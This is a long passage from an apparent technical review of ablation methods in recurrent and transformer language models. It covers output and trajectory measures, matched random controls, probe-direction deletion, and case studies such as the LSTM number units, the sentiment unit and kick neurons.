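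Averaging causes a different problem for KL divergence, because two cuts with the same average can change different numbers of decisions. A cut that produces a divergence of 0.01 at every word has the same average as one that produces a divergence of 1 at one word in 100 and none elsewhere. The first may change many more of the network's decisions, because small shifts can change decisions that were already close. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 transformers. For a given model and set of texts, this rate was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and texts.

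Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, was a better guide. The share of changed decisions was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. A changed decision may be better or worse than the original, so an experimenter still needs a measure based on correct answers.

### Distance between hidden trajectories

Output measures can't show what happens inside the network before the output changes. For that, an experimenter can compare the hidden states of the two runs, $h_t$ when intact and $\tilde h_t$ when silenced:

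$$D_t = \lVert \tilde h_t - h_t \rVert$$

The silenced units are best left out of this sum, because their contribution only reflects the intervention. The remaining distance shows how far the change has spread, and its course over time shows whether the network recovers after brief silencing. If $\log D_t$ rises in a straight line, the difference is growing exponentially. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) used the slope of this line to test recurrent networks trained to reproduce a particular pattern of activity. After training, the average slope was 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) for the trained input and 3.05 for an untrained one. Small disturbances therefore stopped growing only along the trained pattern.

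A large distance between the intact and silenced trajectories does not always mean that the network has lost function. In ARC's two-unit network, zeroing unit 2 at the last step changes the final state whenever that unit is active, but every answer is still correct if ties go to position 1. A network that produces the right wave two steps late can also be far from its intact trajectory at every step.

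A distance measured soon after a disturbance can also mislead. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) disturbed networks that had learned to produce a sine wave. In one of them, a push along the output weights sent the output to about 80, but the network later returned to its original wave. Conversely, a small distance can be serious if it lies in a direction that the readout depends on.

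$D_t$ makes sense only while both runs use the same weights, so that unit 7 means the same thing in each. If the network is retrained after losing a unit, the others may change roles. Dynamical similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the rules that carry activity from one step to the next. As *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes, it fits a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts the next step's activity from the current one, then finds the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two matrices most alike:

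$$d = \min_C \lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1} \rVert$$

Even a good match of this kind concerns the dynamics and doesn't guarantee the same answers.

### Given inputs and self-generated inputs

An experimenter can score a language model on a fixed text or let it generate its own. With a fixed text, the model receives the true next word at each step, regardless of what it predicted, a method called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it receives the word it just generated, so a mistake becomes part of its input.

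A recurrent network's hidden state feeds back in both tests, so damage from silencing can build up even under teacher forcing. The network's own wrong words add to this damage only in the writing test. If a silenced network had an independent 2% chance of an error at each word, it would write 50 words without an error only 36% of the time. If each error made others more likely, long passages would contain even more errors.

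Once the intact and silenced networks have generated different words, comparing them step by step makes little sense, because they are continuing different texts. The experimenter should then either score whole answers or feed both networks the text that the intact one generated. The second option isolates the direct effect of silencing.

Pruned transformers show how large the gap between the two tests can be. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers, or eight feedforward layers, from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters:

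| | Multiple-choice average | Generation average |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Without 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Without 8 feedforward layers | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Compounding is only part of the explanation. Choosing among four options is also easier than choosing among every word in the vocabulary, and He and colleagues found that converting the model's scores into probabilities magnified the changes. Perplexity on fixed text does not always reflect this kind of damage. In one run of *CompressionBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents can compress language models, perplexity improved over successive versions of a model, as did coding and trivia scores, but accuracy on math problems fell from 88% to 72%.

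Researchers disagree about how much errors compound in intact networks. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate when language models write. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They compared the quality of a transformer's continuations of real text with that of its continuations of text it had written itself. Starting from real text improved the scores by less than 1%, and the gap barely grew with longer opening passages. Even after passages of shuffled words, the model wrote fairly good text, and an LSTM behaved similarly in the samples they examined.

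Whether a network recovers from an error probably depends on the task. A story can still make sense after an odd sentence, but a running total stays wrong after one mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on long tasks and found that their earlier mistakes led to more mistakes, and that hiding most of the history helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reported that this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. None of these studies silenced recurrent units, and silencing might also remove whatever lets a network recover.

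### Matched controls

Silencing any ten units may do some harm, so a drop in performance says little about a particular ten until the experimenter compares it with the drop from ten others. With $N$ random groups, of which $n$ do at least as much damage as the chosen group, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

Even if the chosen group does more damage than all the others, $p$ can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than 19 random groups.

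In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that silencing units selected for their response to a task did not do significantly more damage than silencing control units on any of the tests. In 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, they selected the 1% of units that responded most to hard arithmetic, or to stories about people with false beliefs. The controls were the 1% of units with the lowest activation and random units drawn 15 times. On one set of math problems, silencing the units with the lowest activation did the most damage. If "lowest" includes strongly negative values, setting those units to zero was a large change, which would help explain this result.

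The choice of measure can decide whether a control is informative. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied a small Qwen model with 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Skipping all the recurrent layers lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from about 48% to 20.2%, and skipping 18 random layers lowered it to 19.9%. Accuracy could hardly fall further in either case, so it could not distinguish the two versions. Perplexity did distinguish them, rising from 7.6 to about 268,000 without the recurrent layers and to an average of about 1,749,000 without random ones.

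Averages over random controls can also be misleading when the results are heavily skewed, and the individual draws are then more informative. Skipping the 6 attention layers raised perplexity to 625, whereas skipping 6 random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five draws. That average is so high because one draw included the first layer, which is critical, and its perplexity was 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, so a typical random draw did less harm than skipping the attention layers.

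Random units used for comparison should come from the same network as the chosen units, because networks differ in how well they tolerate losing any units. *Slower is Better* (2021) compared ordinary LSTMs with a variant whose forget gates let information fade more slowly. The variant lost accuracy more gradually as random units were silenced five at a time. Silencing the units that held information longest did more damage than silencing random units in the same network.

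### Units that matter at the end of a sentence

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, found two groups of units whose importance depended on the words tested. They used the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, and first measured how long each second-layer unit retained the effect of earlier words.

The experiment used 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". The network read the second part after either the original first part or one of 30 random replacements. The second part was always the same, so any difference in a unit's activity there had to come from the first part. A unit's timescale was the number of words it took for this difference to fall by half. About 70% of the units had a timescale under 3 words, and only about 13% had one over 7.

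Chien and colleagues then looked at the weights from each unit to the input and forget gates of the others. Nine units with medium or long timescales formed a densely connected core, and they called these controllers. Ten others, which they called integrators, had long timescales but a more typical pattern of connections.

They silenced each group and measured the average change in the probability of the correct next word, over 100 batches of 1,000 tokens from Wikipedia. As a control, they silenced equally many random units in the same layer. They scored every token and then, separately, only the last token before each full stop:

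| Silenced group | All tokens | Last token of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | More harm than random units (effect size 4.85) | Less harm (0.67) |
| 10 integrators | Less harm than random units (2.50) | More harm (0.34) |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The integrators seem to help most at the end of a sentence, when the network has the most context to draw on. Sentence endings are too small a share of the text for this to show in the average over all tokens. If sentences have 25 words, for example, the last word makes up only 4% of the test. An experimenter who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the integrators matter less than ordinary units.

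The integrators' effect at the end of sentences is the weakest of the four. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an effect size of 0.34 means that a random batch with the integrators silenced would show more harm than a random control batch only about 60% of the time. Chien and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Their statistical tests compare batches of text, and they don't say how many random groups of units they drew. If they drew only one, the result could depend on which ten units it contained.

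The last word of a sentence has more context than earlier words, but it may also differ in other ways, such as being a noun more often. Comparing words of the same kind at early and late positions would be a stricter test of whether the integrators' role depends on context.

### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

Before-and-after scores are harder to interpret when the experimenter wants to know whether a network needs a particular piece of information. To find where the information is, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read it from the network's activity. A linear probe for a yes-or-no quantity gives a direction $w$, and deleting that direction changes the activity to

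$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

where $w$ has length 1. If $w$ points along the coordinate of a single unit, this sets that unit to zero and leaves the rest alone. In general, it changes many units slightly.

Researchers then commonly take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions depend on the deletion having removed the information. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the altered activity.

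Jiang trained LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), two versions of Mamba and transformers on three tasks. Each network had four layers of 128 units. In the first task, parity, the network had to indicate at each step whether the input so far contained an odd number of 1s. In the second, it had to track the order of three objects as they were rearranged, and in the third, how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested.

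The information was still present after the deletion. For Mamba on parity, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterward. For a transformer on brackets, both were 100% accurate. In 58 of 60 combinations of network, task and random starting point, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original. On tasks with more than two possible answers, a probe has several directions, and a new probe still succeeded after Jiang deleted all of them.

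An example with two coordinates explains how this can happen. Suppose a network stores a value $y$, either 0 or 1, twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and that the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves

$$h' = (0, y)$$

The old probe now always receives 0, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If the later layers use the first copy, the network fails. If they use the second, nothing happens. The information is available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it. (The example depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe that gave equal weight to both would have the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and deleting that would erase both.)

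A large drop in accuracy after deleting one direction shows that the later computation relies on that direction, provided that deleting random directions does little damage. Jiang compared the probe's directions with random ones along which the activity varied about as much, and deleting the random ones barely lowered accuracy. If accuracy doesn't drop, that shows only that the network can do without the one direction deleted.

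Even that conclusion is justified only if the network's activity varies along the direction. In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, activity varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but the deletion barely changed the state, so we can conclude very little from this result.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also differ from the layer where deletion most reduces the model's accuracy. On the bracket task, probes of the same Mamba model were most accurate in its last layer, at 99.0%. Deleting the probe's direction there removed 0.67% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 46.3% four layers earlier.

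### Deleting everything a linear probe can read

A stronger test keeps going until no linear probe can find the information. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. This is iterative nullspace projection. The network then runs with all of these directions deleted, and the control deletes equally many random directions. Jiang reports the damage as

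$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

so that 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to chance.

A refitted probe shows which conclusions an experimenter can draw:

| | Large drop | No drop |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe recovers the information | The later computation relies on the deleted direction | It can do without that direction, but may use another copy |
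| A new probe is at chance | The network needs something in the deleted directions | It does not need the information in a linearly readable form at that point |

Deleting the readable subspace instead of a single direction reversed several earlier results. Deleting one direction had reduced the small networks' performance on parity and the rearrangement task by 0% to 4.9%, though an appendix gives 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. Deleting the subspace caused a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, compared with at most 0.039 for random directions.

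Two larger pretrained models, fine-tuned on parity, showed the same contrast. The targeted deletions caused a relative drop of 0.71 in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 0.89 in Mamba-130M. Deleting the same number of random directions caused drops of only 0.024 and 0.013. The targeted deletions were incomplete because Jiang stopped at 256 of the 768 directions. New probes were still 53.8% accurate in Pythia and 63.5% in Mamba, where chance is 50%. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

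The drops on parity are not very surprising, because the deletions were nearly always in or near the last layer and the probe's target was the same answer that the network had to give. A linear readout can hardly give the right answer once no linear probe can find it. The bracket task is a better test because the deletions were in earlier layers. With 32 directions deleted, the relative drop was 0.83 for the transformer and 0.56 for Mamba, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. The evidence was weaker for the LSTM, where the drop was 0.57, compared with 0.28 for random directions.

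Jiang also changed only what each layer passed upward. The layer's own recurrence still used its unaltered state, as in readout-only silencing, so the results don't show what would happen if the same directions were missing from the recurrent state.

One Mamba network's performance on parity did not drop, even though a new probe was at chance (51.4%) after only 23 deletions. The deletions were in the last layer, which leaves the network little room to recompute the answer, so the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

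Deleting many directions can also remove information that the experimenter meant to keep. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used the same repeated procedure to remove grammatical information from BERT, an early transformer. Removing information about the grammatical relations between words lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 8.7%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT needed the grammatical information.

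A gentler method deleted only one direction for each grammatical category, 41 in all. Each was the direction between the average activity for that category and the average for the others. This gave a clearer result, with accuracy falling to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random deletions.

As a further control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical labels after the deletion, which should restore accuracy if the missing information caused the drop. Accuracy returned to 96.8% after the gentler deletion but only to 87.1% after the repeated one, so the repeated deletion must have removed something else as well. The same control would help show whether the drops in Jiang's networks came from losing the answer itself or from losing other information in the deleted directions.

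## Functions that depend on one or two units

Silencing one hidden unit among hundreds usually changes little, but in some trained networks a particular ability depends on one or two units. In the classic example, from 2019, Lakretz and colleagues found two units in an LSTM language model that carry a subject's grammatical number to its verb. Later work has both supported and qualified their results.

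### Two number units in an English LSTM

The network had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues set its 1,300 units to zero one at a time, each time giving the network the beginnings of sentences, such as "the boy near the cars". They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right form of the verb ("greets") a higher probability than the wrong one ("greet"), so guessing would score 50%.

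They made the sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the easiest sentences, the verb came straight after the subject or after one or two adverbs ("the boy most probably greets"). In harder ones, a longer phrase or a second noun came between them. Two units did far more damage than any others:

| Subject | Between subject and verb | Intact | Unit 776 silenced | Unit 988 silenced |
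|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | nothing, or one or two adverbs | 99.3–100% | little change | little change |
| Plural | "openly and deliberately" | 99.3% | 79.2% | little change |
| Plural | a plural noun | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| Plural | a singular noun | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| Singular | nothing, or one or two adverbs | 99.9–100% | little change | little change |
| Singular | "openly and deliberately" | 98.7% | little change | 82.0% |
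| Singular | a singular noun | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Singular | a plural noun | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural and unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. When the second noun differs in number from the subject, silencing the relevant unit reduces the network's accuracy to near chance.

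Distance also matters when there is no misleading noun. Silencing the relevant unit lowers accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points after the phrase "openly and deliberately", but has almost no effect after two adverbs that are not joined by "and".

This ablation zeroes only a unit's output, so the cell may well have kept storing the grammatical number. But the ablation lasted until the verb, so the network lacked that output when choosing the verb form.

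In a test on a mixture of real sentences, silencing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Averaging over different kinds of sentence can produce this result. If the four kinds in the table that have a second noun were mixed equally, and "little change" counted as zero, losing the plural unit would lower accuracy by about 16 points on average, from drops of 44.0 points in one kind and 20.7 in another. Losing the singular unit lowers accuracy in only one kind, by 33.0 points, so the average drop would be about 8 points, which would itself count as "little change". The real sentences came in a different mixture, but averaging probably hid the singular unit's effect there too.

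### How the gates hold the number

A number unit's gates preserve its stored value until the verb, but its input gate opens fully only for a subject of the unit's own number. The plural unit therefore stores little after a singular subject, and its output is probably already near zero. This would explain why silencing it in these sentences makes so little difference.

Lakretz and colleagues report that both units store their own number as a negative value. The replacement values that De Cao and colleagues later learned for the same two units have the opposite signs, and it isn't clear why.

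The two units also inhibit each other. While one stores its number, its connections push the other's input and forget gates toward closing, which helps the network settle on one answer.

The network also needs a signal for when to keep the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word, and found a small group, which they call syntax units. One of these, unit 1150, becomes more active between the subject and its verb, then drops sharply. It does so even when another clause, with its own verb, comes in between. It has exceptionally positive weights to the number units' forget gates and exceptionally negative weights to their input gates, so while active it helps them keep the stored number and block new ones.

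The evidence that the network needs unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units, because silencing it alone did not do comparable damage. Silencing all the syntax units together did significantly more damage than silencing random groups of the same size in four of five tests, and the difference fell just short of significance in the fifth. The evidence for unit 1150 in particular comes from its activity and its weights.

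### Short-range number units

The network still gets verb agreement right in short sentences when either number unit is silenced, because other units also encode the subject's number, though less reliably. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to tell singular from plural subjects, using the activity of every unit except the two number units. The decoder worked for several words after the subject, but at a second noun of the opposite number it became systematically wrong, because the activity now reflected that noun instead.

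They identified ten of these short-range number units. Silencing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than silencing ten random units did, based on 1,000 random groups. Short-distance agreement therefore also depends on particular units, but on more of them.

These results nearly form a double dissociation. Losing a long-range unit harms agreement across another noun but spares short sentences. To show the reverse, Lakretz and colleagues, who tested the loss of the short-range units only on the easy sentences, would have had to test whether it spares agreement across another noun. It might even improve such agreement, since the short-range units follow the wrong noun. When the intact network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always still encoded the right number.

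### Twenty Italian networks

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 20 Italian LSTMs, each with 1,300 units, because a result from one network could be an accident of its training. Nineteen were new copies of an existing model, trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Italian avoids a problem with English, where the plural form of a verb is usually the same as the infinitive and so is much more common than the singular.

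They silenced each unit alone, ranked the units by the damage, and then silenced the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance with two units silenced, and no network needed more than three silenced to reach chance. As they silenced further units, average accuracy fell to around 10%.

An accuracy of 10% is more informative than one of 50%. A network that had lost the subject's number and had no preference would be right half the time. To be wrong nine times in ten, it must consistently favor the singular. There are two likely reasons for this. The network may choose the singular by default, or it may follow the most recent noun, which in these sentences is singular. Sentences with the numbers reversed can separate the two:

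| Without the subject's number, the network | Plural subject, singular noun between | Singular subject, plural noun between |
|---|---|---|
| has no preference | 50% | 50% |
| always answers singular | 0% | 100% |
| always follows the latest noun | 0% | 0% |

Lakretz and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for singular subjects than for plural ones no matter how many units they silenced. They concluded that all 20 networks had a default bias toward the singular. If so, the long-range units mainly override that default when the subject is plural.

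Setting units to zero could exaggerate the networks' default to the singular. If a unit is far from zero only for plural subjects, setting it to zero imitates a singular subject. In seven of the networks, the most important unit did not have this problem, because it was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Accuracy fell below chance in these networks too, although some of the other silenced units may still have been far from zero only for plural subjects. Repeating the experiment with each unit set to its mean instead would show how much of the bias comes from using zero.

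Italian adjectives agree with the subject's gender, which makes gender a useful comparison. Silencing one unit sharply reduced accuracy, and silencing three brought it near chance, at 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52% for the reverse. Neither score was below chance, so the networks seem to have had no default gender. The remaining units can't have followed the latest noun very strongly either, since that would have pushed both scores well below 50%.

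### Default answers in other networks

It is less clear whether the English LSTM also has a singular default. Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that it would default to the more common plural form, because the intact network handled plural subjects better when the second noun had the opposite number. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same network. They split its score for each verb form into the contributions of each word and of the network's biases. Plural predictions depended strongly on the subject, whereas singular ones did not, which suggested that the singular default was built into the weights.

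The silencing results fit a singular default better than a plural one. Silencing the plural unit lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% when both nouns are plural, but silencing the singular unit makes little difference when both are singular. If the plural were the default, silencing should reduce accuracy less on the plural sentences.

A singular default can also appear before a network has learned agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed 11 transformers through training. After 256 and 512 training steps, the models preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, most chose the correct verb form more than 95% of the time.

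In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 784 units on handwritten digits shown in numerical order. The networks learned to predict each coming digit and cancel its input, and their predictions sharpened as the sequence went on. When the researchers silenced the prediction units, about 17 per network, the predictions stopped improving and stayed close to the median of all the digit images, which is the best guess without information about which digit comes next.

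### One number at a time

If only one or two units can carry grammatical number over a long distance, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. The sentence "the boy that the farmers near the house watch knows the dog" requires this, because the network must keep the number of "boy" until "knows" and, during that time, the number of "farmers" until "watch". The long-range units are already holding the number of "boy" when the network reaches "farmers".

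Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction without silencing any units. When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network did better than chance on the outer verb ("knows" in the English example), even though that verb is further from its subject. On the inner verb ("watch"), it was wrong more often than right. When the inner subject and verb were next to each other, it made fewer errors and stayed above chance, presumably because the short-range units could help. When one subject-verb pair ended before the next began, it made almost no errors.

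The failure supports the silencing results because it occurs in the intact network, so setting units to zero cannot have caused it. Lakretz and colleagues also gave such sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who had to spot verbs with the wrong grammatical number. The students also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but unlike the network, they stayed above chance.

### A unit that ends words too early

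A large drop in performance after silencing one unit shows that the network depends on it, but can give the wrong impression of what the unit does. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to repeat words given as a series of speech sounds. One part of the network encoded the word and another part produced it. The intact network repeated all the real words in the test and 97.25% of the invented ones, such as "quab".

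Dager and colleagues silenced one unit at a time, producing 128 damaged networks. Most of these made errors on fewer than 20% of words. Silencing either of two units caused many more errors, with the error rate reaching up to 80% for unit 49.

The errors made without unit 49 suggest that it keeps the network going to the end of a word, although the error rate alone might suggest that it stores the word. Without the unit, the network could still produce much of each word but often stopped before the end. It therefore failed mainly on long words, and the last sounds lost their usual advantage over those in the middle.

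Dager and colleagues hoped to find separate routes for familiar and new words, as some psychologists propose for people. This would require a double dissociation, in which losing some units mainly harms performance on real words and losing others mainly harms performance on invented ones. They found only units whose loss affected both about equally or harmed performance on invented words more.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws the same distinction between showing that a component matters and showing what role it plays. In its example, suddenly silencing one of a zebra finch's song regions disrupts singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Singing fails at first partly because the sudden silencing disturbs the regions that receive its signals. A recurrent network could respond similarly, because silencing a unit also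 sends unfamiliar values to the others. Experimenters can test a proposed role by predicting which errors silencing should cause, as the early stopping allows them to do for unit 49.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit in a recurrent language model tracks whether a review is favorable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then used the model's final cell state to classify reviews as positive or negative.

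Radford and colleagues found that one unit's final values for film reviews from IMDB formed two clear groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

They also clamped the unit while the network generated reviews. Holding it at 1 produced positive reviews and holding it at −1 produced negative ones, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. The unit can therefore control the tone of the reviews, but neither result shows that the network depends on it.

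Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested what remains without the unit. Using the same network, they trained new classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. This was their accuracy on four collections of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
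|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. The information that Radford and colleagues found in one unit is therefore also present in the others, though less concentrated.

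Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the final state only after the network had read the whole review, and then trained a new classifier. By then the unit had influenced the other units at every step, so some of the information they held may have come from it. The experiment shows that a classifier can do without the unit, but it doesn't test whether the network can. To test that, an experimenter would have to clamp the unit at a neutral value while the network reads, then measure how well the network predicts the rest of the review and whether the other units still encode sentiment.

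The final state also captures less of a review's sentiment than the high scores suggest. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Stanford reviews, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review was unaffected. Radford and colleagues had likewise described the sentiment unit as tracking the local tone of a review.

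Later language models also represent sentiment compactly, though not necessarily in one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, across a range of models, sentiment is mostly captured by a single direction in activation space. Silencing any one unit might remove only a small part of such a direction.

### Kick neurons

Some small groups of units trigger a change instead of storing information. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found such units in simple recurrent networks that emulate hidden Markov models, which are random processes that switch between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. Their simplest example had two states, one that almost always produced a 1 and one that almost always produced a 3, with a 5% chance of switching at each step.

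Torre and colleagues trained networks of 150 ReLU units to produce sequences with the same statistics, giving them only random noise as input. Without noise, a trained network settled into a single unchanging state. With noise, its activity stayed in one region for a while, where the network mostly produced one output, and then moved quickly to another region.

Six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, started these crossings. They form two groups of three, and each group triggers movement in one direction. While the network stays in a region, the summed input to these units is strongly negative, so their output is zero. As the activity drifts toward the edge of the region, their input approaches zero, and a little more noise can push it above zero. The three units in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group, so once they start firing, the network leaves the region.

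The noise reaches the kick neurons largely through two bigger populations, comprising about 70 units. Each population excites itself, inhibits the other and builds up the effects of the random input over many steps. It also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

To test this account, Torre and colleagues ran the network for 60 steps from the same starting point and with the same noise, changing only the intervention:

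| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The network switches between regions |
| Kick neurons silenced | It stays in its current region |
| Noise from the populations that drive them blocked | It stays in its current region |
| Kick neurons' activity or their noise doubled | It overshoots the other region |
| Control manipulation of units outside those populations | It still switches |

A state in the original process lasts 20 steps on average, so 60 steps is long enough for several switches. Every run used the same noise, so the silenced network cannot simply have received weaker noise.

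Zero is an unusually good replacement value here because a kick neuron already outputs zero between crossings, so silencing it changes nothing until it would have fired. Blocking the noise that drives the kick neurons has the same effect as silencing them, which supports the proposed causal chain. The control manipulation is a fair comparison for blocking that noise, but silencing many random groups of three units would be a closer comparison for silencing the kick neurons themselves.

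Networks that imitated more complicated processes repeated the same arrangement, with separate crossings between different pairs of regions. These networks are small and perform a narrow task, so they can't show whether larger recurrent models contain similar triggers.

### Finding the units that matter

Recording activity does not reliably identify influential units. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent agents to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On some trials no cue marked the zone, so the agents had to work out their position from their varying speed. Many units helped represent that position.

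Hawes and Nolan silenced units and measured how far the agent's most likely stopping place moved. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by this measure, shifted the stopping place predictably. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their contribution to the main patterns of activity. Units with similar activity could have very different effects on where the agent stopped. A few units can therefore strongly influence a function without holding all the information it uses.

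The number of units that matter can also change during training. In Pythia-1B, the largest model that Yao and colleagues studied, agreement at first depended on a diffuse group of neurons. The group shrank over training while accuracy stayed high. By the end, 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 feedforward neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues examined their LSTMs only after training, so the number units they found might also have emerged from a larger group.

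Broader tests of transformers show milder effects. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues silenced the top 0.5% of units for each grammatical phenomenon, accuracy fell by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for random units. Silencing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 15.17%, but silencing random units lowered it almost as much, by 12.72%. The two LSTM number units make up 0.15% of their network. The comparison is uneven because the large LSTM effects come from the hardest sentences, while the transformer figures are averages over many phenomena.

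Finding a small group of neurons that matters also doesn't show that it is the only one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that a few neurons from a larger group were usually enough to change a model's answer, and that in many cases entirely different subsets could each do this. Twelve neurons chosen for the damage they caused also passed the usual comparison with random neurons, but a group could pass such tests with no sign that it held information specific to the question.

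Lakretz and colleagues tested all 1,300 units in their English LSTM one at a time, but they did not test every pair. The 1,298 units other than the two number units form 841,753 pairs, and some of those pairs might matter even though neither unit matters alone. De Cao and colleagues used learned masks to search the same network and found further units that could help change the verb.

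## Functions that survive the loss of units

When a network performs as well without a unit as with it, there are four possible reasons:

- The unit does nothing for the task.
- Other units carry the same information.
- The loss disturbs the hidden state, but later steps correct it.
- The network has lost something that the test doesn't require.

The score looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

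### Tests for each explanation

| Why the score held | Further experiment | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is unused | Silence it along with many different groups of other units | Adding the unit to a group never adds damage |
| Other units carry the same information | Silence the unit and its suspected duplicates together | The joint loss does more harm than the separate losses added up |
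| Later steps correct the state | Silence the unit briefly, either early or just before the answer, and track the distance from the intact run | The distance shrinks after the cut, and a late cut does more harm than an early one |
| The test doesn't require the function | Use a different task or a more sensitive score | Damage appears that the original test missed |

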